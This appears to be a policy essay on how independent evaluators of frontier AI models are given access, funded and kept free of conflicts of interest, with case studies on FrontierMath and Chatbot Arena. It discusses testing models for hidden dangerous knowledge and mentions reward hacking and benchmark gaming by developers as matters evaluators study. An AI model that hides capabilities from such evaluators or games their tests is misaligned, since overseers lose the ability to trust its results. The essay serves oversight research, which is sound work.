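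The White House accord of September 29, 2026 has no legal force, so it took effect without any of these delays. Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. A company that expects an audit to embarrass it can withdraw, postpone the audit or narrow its scope, and no official could fine it for doing so.

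### One refusal under each set of rules

Suppose a developer releases a chatbot that refuses all requests for help with pathogens. An evaluator asks for the checkpoint saved just before safety training, to find out whether the model has dangerous knowledge that it was only trained to withhold. The developer refuses, citing the risk that the checkpoint could be stolen.

Neither CAISI nor the UK institute can compel the developer to hand over the checkpoint. Either can warn its own government, which may have other ways to apply pressure, and if its agreement allows, it can tell the public that its test was limited. The June executive order and the White House accord don't change either institute's position.

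In the EU, an evaluator working under the code cannot enforce access to the checkpoint in court. The developer could hire a less demanding evaluator instead, although it might have to justify that to the AI Office. The Commission, however, could appoint the same evaluator as its expert and require access. The developer might argue that the law covers only the model it put on the market. But the Commission's guidelines treat a model's development from the start of its main training run as part of one life cycle, which supports a broader reading. A company with €20 billion in annual turnover that refused access would risk a fine of up to €600 million.

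In California or New York, the refusal would not break any duty to admit outsiders. An organization designated under SB 813 could decline to verify the model, but the developer could release it anyway. In Illinois, the evaluator would have to wait until 2028. Even then, an auditor checking compliance would have a good claim to access the checkpoint only if the developer had promised to test it or the auditor needed it to check another promise.

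Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, an IVO could insist on the checkpoint if it was reasonably necessary for the assessment. A developer that refused would face a fine of up to $1 million a day. Even the smallest company in this group, with just over $5 billion in revenue over three years, takes in about $4.6 million a day, so it could afford to refuse for quite a while. The government's power to ask a court for an injunction is therefore more useful than the fine. The bill would not help a university researcher whom the developer had not hired.

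None of these arrangements gives the evaluator a quick decision from a neutral body. Kalkar and colleagues propose an arbitration authority for such disputes. The developer would have to offer an alternative, much as platforms must under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, and the authority would decide whether it was good enough. In this case the developer might offer to run the evaluator's test on the checkpoint while the evaluator watched. If the evidence was still insufficient, the evaluator could report that, and Kalkar and colleagues want such a report to count as a valid result. This rule is valuable because an evaluator may otherwise feel pressure to declare that there are no problems just because it found none.

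### Doubts about institutes and audits

One objection to public institutes is that governments can redirect them, as Britain and the US already have. In February 2025 Britain changed its institute's name from "Safety" to "Security" and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The US institute, now called CAISI, also dropped "Safety" from its name, and MeriTalk reports that it renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. CAISI also has to stay on good terms with the companies it examines because, according to NIST, it is the industry's main contact in the US government for testing and joint research.

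An elected government is entitled to set priorities for a public body, and cyberattacks and biological weapons are sensible ones. Private evaluators may also be influenced by their donors and opinions. Kalkar and colleagues cite researchers who warn that evaluators and developers' staff often belong to the same social circles and think alike about AI risks, which could narrow what both groups look for. Political control is riskiest when a country has only one body with good access, because a single minister can then end a whole line of research. Institutes in other countries and private evaluators that no minister controls help reduce this risk. A law could also list the subjects an institute must cover and protect its right to publish, so that a government would at least have to change direction in public.

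Secrecy is a more immediate problem in the United States. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked Trump to release the confidential framework for reviewing frontier models under his June order. They asked only for the rules of the process, not test results. Publishing most of those rules seems unlikely to help an attacker.

Classified findings can still be useful. An official who learns that a model can hack into power stations can warn the operators privately, and publishing the details might make an attack more likely. But voters and customers can't judge whether the government responded well to a finding they have never heard of. Kalkar and colleagues suggest giving the company and its overseer the full report, policymakers anonymous results from many evaluations, and the public a statement of what the evaluator tested, the overall result and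 its limits. CAISI could adopt something like the public statement now. A list of the models it has tested, how long it had with each, and whether the developer refused any request would reveal very little.

The FRONTIER Act would require a redacted public report, but it would exempt the material sent to the Commerce Department from freedom of information requests.

Mandatory audits could also become a formality. If an auditor only compares a company's conduct with the company's own framework, the easiest way to pass is to write a vague framework. A survey report quoted by Kalkar and colleagues says that an evaluation limited to what the developer chooses to show is "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them". IVOs under the FRONTIER Act would judge the framework itself, which is better, but the bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Nobody knows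 how to measure either reliably, so two honest IVOs could easily reach opposite conclusions, and a developer could hire the more optimistic one.

The bill has some protection against this. An IVO can lose its license if a model it verified turns out to lack adequate safeguards, and the Commerce Department can order another assessment to check its findings. However, an IVO keeps its license if it identified the problem in advance and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. A cautious IVO may therefore report every weakness it can think of, which could make the serious ones hard to find. The department could partly prevent this by requiring IVOs to rank their findings. It would also need enough technical staff to repeat a few assessments each year without notice, which would give IVOs a good reason to do their work properly.

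## Payment, shareholdings and careers as conflicts of interest

Many evaluators have something to lose if they annoy the developer, which gives officials more reason to repeat their assessments. The developer may pay the evaluator's fee, hire its staff later, or decide whether it ever tests another unreleased model. None of these ties proves that a report is wrong, and the evaluators may sincerely feel no pressure. But officials can rarely check the results themselves, so they have to consider what the evaluators stood to lose.

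### Fees and repeat business

A developer that chooses and pays its own evaluator can hire a different one next year. Suppose an evaluator has a five-year contract that pays $1 million a year, and a harsh report would raise its chance of losing the whole contract by 20 percentage points. The harsh report would cost the evaluator an expected $1 million (0.2 × $5 million). The evaluator can avoid that cost without falsifying anything, for instance by stopping after 300 trials when it had time for 3,000, or by calling a failure minor.

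The risk of exposure gives an evaluator a reason not to soften a report. If a softened report has a 10 percent chance of being exposed, and exposure would cost the evaluator $6 million of other work, the expected cost is $600,000 and softening is still profitable. At a 20 percent chance, the expected cost rises to $1.2 million and softening loses money. Few evaluators would do this calculation, and many would publish the harsh report whatever it cost them. Still, a valuable reputation protects readers much better when someone is likely to catch a bad report.

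Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and this conflict of interest distorted the ratings. Kalkar and colleagues recount that if one agency refused a bank a top rating, the bank would go to another. Securities backed by risky mortgages ended up with the highest rating.

Some AI evaluators sell services to the companies whose models they judge. LMArena (2026), which ranks models using feedback from millions of users, also sells evaluations to developers and lists OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies it works with. Its paid service reached an annual rate of more than $30 million within four months. Because users supply the judgments, LMArena's staff have less opportunity to favor a customer than a red team writing a report would. But they still decide how to run the comparisons, and a customer unhappy with its rank can buy evaluations elsewhere.

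### Other business with the developer

An evaluator's other contracts with a developer can be worth more than the evaluation. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its books. Andersen overlooked signs of fraud, and Enron's collapse destroyed thousands of jobs and pensions.

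Accenture has a similar double role at Anthropic. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced that the two companies were forming a joint business group to help other companies adopt Claude, and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on it. Nine months later, Anthropic chose Accenture as an embedded evaluator, with Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leading the work. If Faculty reported that Claude was unsafe, Accenture's consultants would have more trouble selling it.

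The open letter that evaluators published in September would rule this out. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, the signatories say that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with frontier developers, that developers should not own or govern them, and that no payment should depend on the findings. The letter doesn't forbid payment itself. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the joint business group conflicts with the letter.

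Accenture could survive losing Anthropic's business far more easily than a small nonprofit could survive losing its main client. The arrangement is also not exclusive, since the Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that Accenture may work with other developers and Anthropic may add other evaluators. But Faculty's managers may care about the joint business even if Accenture does not need it, and Arthur Andersen's large size did not prevent its audit failures at Enron.

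Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year. By comparison, METR reported about $71 million in total funding commitments in August 2026. Anthropic says it is paying Accenture directly because the work is urgent, and that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. If that shift takes several years, Accenture may become the largest evaluator in the field while Anthropic is still paying it.

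### Free tokens and the need for access

METR takes no fee for its risk assessments, so it has no contract to lose. But it accepts model access and free tokens, which METR says have come from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. It uses the tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations. If a developer withdrew them, METR's everyday work would cost more, including its work on other companies' models. Free tokens that save an evaluator $1 million a year give it the same reason for caution as a $1 million fee.

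An evaluator with enough donations could buy its own tokens, but access is harder to replace. Experts told Reuters they worry about evaluators' independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who carries out the reviews. If a developer stops inviting an evaluator, the evaluator also loses some of its appeal to donors and recruits, who may have come to it because of that access.

Refusing money doesn't remove this pressure. METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, but Anthropic could still review and edit METR's summary. METR approved the final text.

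METR has still published findings that a developer might dislike. In November 2026, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, METR reported that the company was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive had called for the industry to slow down while METR was doing the research. The report is some evidence that METR will embarrass a company it depends on, but the evidence would be stronger if the finding had been bad for business. Investors may well welcome faster development. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

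### Shares, former jobs and future jobs

An organization with no financial ties can still employ people who have them. Koivula and Tlaie note that some evaluators come from AI companies and hold shares they usually can't sell for some time. A researcher with $2 million of shares in her former employer would lose $20,000 if her report lowered the company's value by 1 percent, which might not tempt her to change the report. The temptation would be much greater if the report delayed a public share sale on which most of her savings depended. An index fund that contains a few AI companies creates a far weaker conflict, because one report can hardly affect its value.

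The prospect of a job with a developer can influence researchers who own no shares. METR's founder, posting as elizabethbarnes, wrote that the organization has to compete with developers for staff and that AI companies' "skyrocketing" pay makes recruiting harder. A researcher who could earn far more at a developer may not want to offend it. The prospect of a job can also benefit the public, because finding a serious fault that everyone else missed is a good way to impress an employer. The danger is greatest when a researcher is already discussing a job with the company under review.

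Former employees of a developer know where to look for problems, and old colleagues who trust them may speak more openly. But former employees may also give friends there the benefit of the doubt, or hold a grudge. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replied that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. This reply addresses direct payment, but not personal ties or donors who have invested in a developer.

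### What METR and Apollo allow

METR's rules on donations have become stricter. Barnes once wrote that METR was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies, as long as the donors were not senior decision-makers and the gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR now refuses all such gifts. For particular assessments, it promises to disclose any conflict it can't remove. Some of its money comes from government sources, including the UK AI Security Institute and a small contract to advise the European AI Office.

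Apollo Research, by contrast, argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should receive fair pay, as they do in larger and older industries, and it generally asks clients for the market price. It refuses any fee that depends on the outcome, as well as separate grants or investments from organizations it evaluates. It also bars anyone with a financial interest in the client from taking part in the evaluation.

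| Evaluator | Payment by developers | Other ties | Stated limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | None for risk assessments | Free access and tokens | No donations from frontier developers' employees |
| Apollo Research | Market-rate fees | No separate grants or investments from clients | No fee that depends on the result; staff with a financial interest stand aside |
| Accenture | Anthropic pays directly | Joint business group with Anthropic | Anthropic favors pooled or government money later |
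| LMArena | Paid evaluation services | Ranks companies it works with | Open-source methodology |

Apollo has a good argument that unpaid evaluation can't grow with demand. When evaluators work for free, donors in effect subsidize some of the world's richest companies, and a foundation that changes its priorities can leave nobody to do the work. A written contract also makes the relationship easier to see than a series of favors. But a ban on fees that depend on the result covers only the current contract. The developer can pay in full for a harsh report and never hire the evaluator again, and in the $1 million example the evaluator's entire loss was that future work.

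METR's policy of refusing fees is the safer of the two for now, because it gives readers one less reason to doubt the results. It would be hard for every evaluator to adopt, though, because their combined work could then grow only as fast as donations and grants.

### Evidence from sponsored research

Medicine has the most evidence on whether a sponsor's money changes results. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a Cochrane systematic review, covers 75 papers comparing manufacturer-sponsored drug and device studies with studies that had other sponsors. The manufacturers' studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the treatment worked (95 percent confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If half of the other studies were favorable on each measure, about 64 percent of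 the manufacturers' studies would have favorable results and 67 percent favorable conclusions.

The conclusions also matched the results about 17 percent less often in sponsored studies. If the same is true of AI evaluations, people who read only the summary may be misled about the results.

The comparison doesn't prove that sponsorship caused the whole difference, because companies may pay for trials of drugs they already expect to work. Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. For side effects, the confidence interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93, so the review doesn't show whether sponsored studies reported them more or less favorably.

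Sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard measures of quality and better on blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who receives the treatment), so these measures did not explain the pattern. A sponsor can get a favorable result from a well-run trial by comparing its drug with a weak alternative or a low dose of a good one. Similarly, an AI developer could get a favorable result by inviting tests for a danger its model is unlikely to pose. Reviewers who looked only at how well the evaluator ran those tests would miss the problem.

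The figure of 1.27 itself should not be applied to AI. A favorable drug result means the drug beat the alternative, but "favorable" has no fixed meaning in AI, where a high score on a hacking test may be good for sales and bad for safety. The bias in AI could be larger, because drug companies usually have to register their trials in advance and show regulators detailed data, while AI evaluators face fewer such checks. It could also be smaller, because METR and some other evaluators take no fee.

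There are probably too few AI evaluations to measure the effect of payment yet. A study would need roughly 200 evaluations in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 50 and 64 percent. Researchers could get an answer sooner by giving paid and unpaid evaluators the same checkpoint and questions and comparing their reports. Even a dozen pairs would show whether the two groups described the same failures differently.

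Social media research is a closer comparison for AI research. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) examined studies in leading journals and found that about half had ties to industry through earlier funding, collaboration or employment. Most of these ties went undisclosed, which shows that a journal's disclosure rules achieve little if nobody checks the declarations. Studies with industry ties tended to pay less attention to the effects of platform-wide features. This doesn't prove that the ties changed anyone's agenda, because companies may prefer to work with researchers who already study other topics. Many people who study AI publish in the same journals, and some have worked with the same companies.

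### An experiment on who pays the auditor

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a remedy in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many industrial plants had to commission a yearly pollution audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Working with the state's pollution regulator, the researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to new rules for two years, while the rest kept the old system.

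Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random instead of letting the plant choose. The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool, so the plant could neither withhold payment nor promise more work. Independent technical staff then back-checked the auditors by repeating their measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

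The old system was largely corrupt. Auditors under it reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, when the true figure was 59 percent. Many of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so better auditors can't explain the whole improvement.

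The plants' average emissions also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the worst polluters cut theirs. The regulator could punish plants that broke the limits, so an honest report gave them a reason to pollute less.

This is stronger evidence than the medical review, because the plants that came under the new rules were chosen at random. But the researchers introduced several changes together, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect came from central payment and how much from the back-checks. A government that copied only the central pool might get a smaller effect.

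Back-checks would suit AI evaluations that produce a number. If an evaluator reports that a chatbot refuses 97 percent of dangerous requests, a second team can send a random sample of the same prompts to the same checkpoint. The developer would have to keep that checkpoint, because an update could change the results and make an honest evaluator look dishonest. If the second team repeats one test in five at random, it has an 89 percent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of repeating at least one of ten distorted tests. Rerunning a finished test also takes skilled staff far less time than designing one, which matters when few people can do the work.

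Back-checks work less well for judgments, because two honest teams can read the same transcripts and disagree about whether a model was trying to deceive anyone. For such questions, a back-check would be most useful for catching omissions, such as a troubling transcript left out of the report.

### Paying from a common fund

Koivula and Tlaie would apply central payment to AI through a shared fund that chooses and pays the evaluators. Leading developers would each contribute 0.05 percent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million per company in 2025. In the $1 million example, the developer could no longer cancel the contract, so the expected cost to the evaluator of a harsh report would fall to almost nothing, unless the people running the fund wanted to please the developer.

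Under the proposed plan, the Frontier Model Forum would set up the fund and provide its initial money. An independent nonprofit would then run it with advice from industry and civil society. This creates a real risk, because the Forum's members are the companies under review and could stop contributing if the fund hired evaluators they disliked.

Kalkar and colleagues propose a compulsory version. A law would make developers pay into a fund in advance, and a publicly accountable body would approve its budget. Developers and evaluators would have no role in governing the fund. It would pay evaluators at agreed stages of their work, with nothing extra for a clean result or a long list of faults. Part of the money would go into a protected reserve for repeat tests that neither developers nor the original evaluator could block. The proposal therefore includes central payment and back-checks,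 the main parts of the Gujarat reform.

The compulsory model has precedents. American public companies pay fees to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects their auditors, and drug companies have paid toward the government's review of their products since 1992. Companies can also fund oversight voluntarily. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to pay for the first six years of its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on its platforms. Anthropic could do the same with several years of Accenture's fees and let independent trustees decide whether to dismiss the firm. The pressure would be much weaker until the money ran low.

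A fund would solve the shortage of money much faster than the shortage of people. Five companies paying the lowest contribution in Koivula and Tlaie's proposal would provide $50 million a year. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated that a moderately deep audit costs $1 million or more, so this would pay for at most 50 audits a year. If each took six people four months, as Apollo's pilot at OpenAI did, 50 audits would occupy 100 people for a year. METR lists 25 technical staff, and Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR is struggling to hire enough researchers despite the money it has raised.

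The fund should therefore spend heavily on training at first. Kalkar and colleagues would reserve part of the fund for shared methods, training and new organizations. The fund would also need the freedom to pay well, since government salary caps would make it hard to compete with developers for the same researchers.

### Taking the choice away from the developer

A developer that can't cancel a contract can still pick a lenient evaluator. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let the developer choose its evaluator, and the Gujarat experiment suggests that much of the problem would then remain.

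Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators bid for each assessment. A committee whose members serve fixed terms and follow conflict-of-interest rules would choose among the qualified bids, and it would consider price only when comparing bids that were good enough. The developer could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict or lacked a necessary skill, but could not name a replacement.

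British financial regulation offers a simpler model that needs no fund. The Financial Conduct Authority can order an outside review of a firm and appoint the reviewer itself, while the firm pays. An AI regulator with similar powers could start with a single developer. The reviewer's next assignment would depend more on the regulator's opinion than on the developer's.

Random assignment would be hard to copy exactly. Gujarat had hundreds of plants, but only a few organizations can assess whether a model helps with biological weapons, and some may have conflicts. If three remain after those with conflicts are excluded, a random draw is still worthwhile, because the developer can't reward one of them in advance for a favorable report. If only one remains, the regulator has no choice and should say so in the published report.

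Koivula and Tlaie also recommend rotating evaluators after a set period, as Britain requires for the auditors of listed companies. Rotation prevents a comfortable relationship from lasting for decades. But scarce knowledge would be wasted if METR had to leave Anthropic just as it had learned how the company's internal systems work. For the next few years, it would make more sense to replace the lead evaluator every two or three years and keep the same organization.

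### Rules for individuals

Kalkar and colleagues endorse a rule that evaluators should not assess a company if they or their immediate family directly own its shares. This is a sensible minimum for lead evaluators, because they decide which findings appear on the first page of the report. The rule should also cover shares in a direct competitor. As written, it would let a former OpenAI employee who still owns OpenAI shares lead an assessment of Anthropic, even though she has a financial reason to judge it harshly.

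A ban on evaluators owning shares in AI developers would exclude some of the field's best-informed people, especially those who can't sell. They could still explain a company's training methods to the team without writing or approving the report. The ban should exclude fewer people once developers list their shares on a stock exchange and former employees can sell. A regulator could adopt the ban for lead evaluators now and extend it to whole teams later.

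Cooling-off periods are more burdensome. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that people wait both before evaluating a former employer and before joining a company they have evaluated. The first wait is manageable, since an evaluator hired from Google can spend a year evaluating OpenAI's models. The second makes evaluation a worse career, because it temporarily rules out the best-paid jobs in the field. It may also be hard to enforce, because METR, OpenAI and Anthropic are all in California, where the law voids most contracts that stop people from taking a new job. Developers could each refuse to hire people who had recently evaluated them, but an agreement among developers to do so might break antitrust law.

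A license condition would be safer. It would require a short wait only for senior evaluators, and only before they joined a company they had assessed. The fund or regulator should pay them during the wait. Requiring everyone else to report job talks immediately and leave the assessment would prevent the worst conflict and place very little burden on the field.

The same reasoning applies to organizations. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit, and Kalkar and colleagues say evaluators should not sell advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. Under that rule, Accenture would have to give up either the evaluation or at least part of its business with Anthropic. This would remove a well-staffed supplier during a shortage. As a temporary compromise, Accenture could supply engineers and computing work while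 an evaluator without commercial ties designed the tests and wrote the conclusions.

### Registers and AEF-1

A public register of evaluators' ties to AI companies needs almost no specialist labor, so it could start immediately. For each assessment, it would list fees, the market value of free tokens, other contracts, donors with large holdings in AI companies, and the lead evaluators' shares and recent employers. Including the value of tokens would let readers compare an evaluator that takes $500,000 in credits with one that takes $500,000 in fees. The exact size of a person's holding could stay private, since readers only need to know whether it is large enough to matter.

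Evaluators who follow AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's voluntary standard, already disclose some of the conditions of their evaluations, such as SecureBio's four days with Astra. Governments could require an AEF-1 disclosure before relying on any outside evaluation. Even evaluators with embarrassing ties would then have a reason to make one.

Disclosure doesn't reduce the bias in a report, and it can even make an evaluator feel free to favor a client because readers have been warned. The undisclosed ties in social media research also suggest that someone has to check the entries in a register. Each year, an official could compare a random sample of entries with employment records and contracts, and publish the names of evaluators whose entries were wrong.

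### Dependence on donors

Evaluators that refuse developers' money usually rely on philanthropy, which brings its own pressures. The Audacious Project, a group of donors housed at the conference organization TED, committed about $38 million in 2024 to a joint project by METR and the research institute RAND (RAND, 2024). METR says its first large institutional funding came from the Audacious Project. An evaluator that loses a donor of this size may have to lay off staff it took years to recruit.

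Donors can also reward particular findings, though most foundations would deny doing so, as would developers. Suppose a foundation that fears an AI catastrophe gives an evaluator $1 million a year for five years, and a reassuring report would raise the chance of losing the grant by 20 percentage points. The reassuring report then costs the evaluator an expected $1 million, the same as the harsh report did under the developer's contract.

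METR's current supporters include several foundations, individual donors, pooled funds and a government institute, so losing any one donor over a disagreement shouldn't ruin it unless that donor gives far more than the rest. An evaluator could protect itself further by capping each donor's share at, say, a fifth of its budget and asking for several years' funding upfront. A new organization with only one willing donor couldn't operate under such a cap, so it would have to phase the cap in.

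The Health Effects Institute, an American organization that studies air pollution, is funded jointly by the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor vehicle industry, which have opposing interests. One committee of scientists oversees the research and a separate committee reviews the results, both independently of the sponsors. When industry disputed a Harvard study linking fine-particle pollution to early deaths, the institute organized a reanalysis of the confidential data. In 2000 the new team largely confirmed the original findings, so an organization partly funded by carmakers produced work that supported tighter pollution rules.

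An AI institute could work the same way, with half its money from a levy on developers and half from government. It would be especially useful for disputes over confidential data, such as the internal records behind METR's report on Anthropic. The balance would fail if both funders wanted the same answer, for example because the government saw the developers as national champions in a race with China. Foundations could then become a third source of funding, large enough to keep the institute running if either the developers or the government withdrew.

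## How much of the evidence comes from developers

How much these conflicts of interest matter depends partly on how much of the evidence developers produce themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, mapped every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to its evaluator and the evaluator's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68 percent were internal. Outsiders carried out the other 166 or so, about two per card.

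The outside evaluations are also less varied than that number suggests. The same evaluators appear in several developers' cards, and some receive money from developers whose models they help evaluate. If one of these groups scores biology answers too leniently, the same mistake may appear in the cards of three or four companies. The evaluators' funding comes mainly from a small set of foundations, companies and governments, and it was significantly more concentrated than it would be if money reached evaluators at random. The outside evidence on several developers can therefore depend on the same few funders, though this doesn't show that any funder influenced a result.

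The count includes only evaluations that developers chose to cite. Developers presumably run many internal tests that do not appear in system cards. If they ran one unpublished internal test for every published one, the internal share would be 81 percent. Outsiders also publish studies that no system card cites, and adding 100 of those to the original count would lower the internal share to 57 percent. The figure of 68 percent therefore describes system cards better than the evidence as a whole. The count also gives a benchmark that ran overnight the same weight as a month of red teaming.

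A developer that doubled its own testing would look worse on this measure but might well release a safer model, so a high share of internal evidence isn't necessarily bad. Officials would learn more if they knew how many of the claims behind each release decision an outsider had checked.

### Which topics get studied

Developers also influence which questions researchers ask. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. With help from an OpenAI model, they picked out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sorted them by topic. They divided credit by authorship, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

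By this count, the companies produced 1,527 papers on generative AI and the universities 3,578. The company papers averaged 78 citations and the university papers 22, so company research probably has more influence on what other people study.

The researchers also searched titles and abstracts for words related to eight areas of risk. Only 4 percent of company papers and 6 percent of university papers matched. The table converts their counts to rates per 1,000 papers, which differ widely by topic.

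| Topic | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 5.9 | 14.8 |
| Misinformation | 5.2 | 14.8 |
| Finance | 5.9 | 10.1 |
| Hiring, advertising and marketing | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| Persuasion, flattery, addiction and reward hacking | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| Audits, standards and disclosure | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Copyright | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Hallucinations and coding errors | 15.7 | 7.8 |

Companies gave much less attention than universities to medicine and misinformation, but twice as much to hallucinations and coding errors, which paying customers notice quickly. Both groups neglected persuasion and related topics almost equally. None of their 22 papers in that area covered addiction or people's relationships with chatbots.

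Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a preoccupation with existential risk. Their counts fit that explanation but don't test it. Universities neglected many of the same topics, perhaps because their researchers lack data on how people use the products. Safety and reliability was the subject of 16 percent of company papers and 12 percent of university papers. Keyword searches also miss papers that use different words and research that companies don't publish. Companies may be withholding more research than before. Google DeepMind's published output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and Strauss and colleagues cite reporting that it may be holding back research for competitive reasons.

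Some of the gaps have narrowed since March 2025. Anthropic, for instance, has studied emotional conversations with Claude. But in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel and colleagues (2025) found a similar division of labor in a different set of documents: 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 outside sources. The developers' reporting on bias, privacy, environmental impact and labor was sparse and often superficial. Outsiders can fill only part of this gap, because they can test a public chatbot for bias but can't measure how much electricity its training used.

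### The FrontierMath dispute

A developer can also have better access to the test itself than its rivals do. In November 2024 Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult, unpublished mathematics problems. OpenAI then announced a record score for its o3 model. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission under their contract to disclose that OpenAI had funded the benchmark, so it did not disclose this until around the time of the o3 announcement.

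According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems for the benchmark and owned them. It had access to the problems and solutions, except for a holdout set of 50 whose solutions Epoch would withhold. Epoch was still finalizing that set when it published this account, after OpenAI announced o3. More than 60 mathematicians helped write the problems. The Decoder reports a claim that they did not know OpenAI was involved, and Epoch conceded that many did not.

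Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied to the criticism under a post on the forum LessWrong titled *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. He said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. OpenAI could keep that promise and still benefit, for example by using the problems to choose between model checkpoints or by training on new problems similar to the ones its model had failed. Nothing in Epoch's account or Besiroglu's reply suggests that OpenAI did either, but outsiders had no way to check.

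The holdout set can reveal only a large advantage. If a model solves about a quarter of the problems, chance alone could easily make its scores on 250 open problems and 50 hidden ones differ by 13 percentage points.

In 2026 an AI-assisted review by Epoch AI flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The final count was higher. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the June update addressed errors in 42 percent of problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. Only 12 of the remaining 338 problems are public. Secrecy keeps the rest out of models' training data, but it also meant that few outside mathematicians could look for mistakes.

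Epoch now states on the benchmark's page that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. In *Support us*, Epoch commits to disclosing industry sponsorship and data access agreements, and says that it invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks. Readers can take these ties into account, but OpenAI keeps the advantage its access gives it. Epoch's Open Problems collection avoids much of this difficulty. It includes only unsolved problems whose solutions a computer can verify, so there is no secret list of answers to share.

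### The leaderboard dispute

Chatbot Arena, LMArena's public ranking of language models, uses votes instead of an answer key. Users type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analyzed two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers, and concluded that a few developers had an unfair advantage. Meta privately tested 27 versions on the Arena in one month before releasing Llama 4. Developers did not have to publish the scores of versions they dropped.

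Choosing the best of many scores favors lucky ones. If all 27 versions were equally good and each score had a standard error of 10 points, the top version would look about 20 points better than it was. Singh and colleagues ran a simulation in which private testing could add about 100 points. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation's result depended on an arbitrary amount of noise, and put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. On the usual scale for such scores, a lead of 11 points means winning about 52 percent of decided votes, and a lead of 100 points means 64 percent.

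LMArena has the better argument about luck, because new votes after a model's release gradually correct an inflated score. But a developer that privately tests 27 versions also learns which kinds of answers the Arena's voters like, and new votes don't remove that advantage. LMArena says that helping developers find their best model is good. That is true if the voters' preferences match what people need elsewhere, but a confident, friendly answer may win votes even when it is wrong.

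The two sides also disagreed about data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data, which developers can use for training. LMArena said the paper had put open models' share at 8.8 percent when it was 40.9 percent. Most of this difference comes from how "open" is defined. The paper put fully open-source models at 8.9 percent and other models with published weights at 29.7 percent, a total of 38.6 percent.

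In a separate experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 percent. The model's win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the gain may not carry over to human votes. That is a fair objection to the size of the effect, but it doesn't show that the data are useless.

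Both sides had conflicts of interest. Several Cohere employees co-wrote the paper, and Cohere, itself a developer, had complained to LMArena that its model seemed to appear too rarely. LMArena needs developers to supply models and has since started selling them evaluations. LMArena also pointed out that Cohere had tested nine unreleased models in early 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI.

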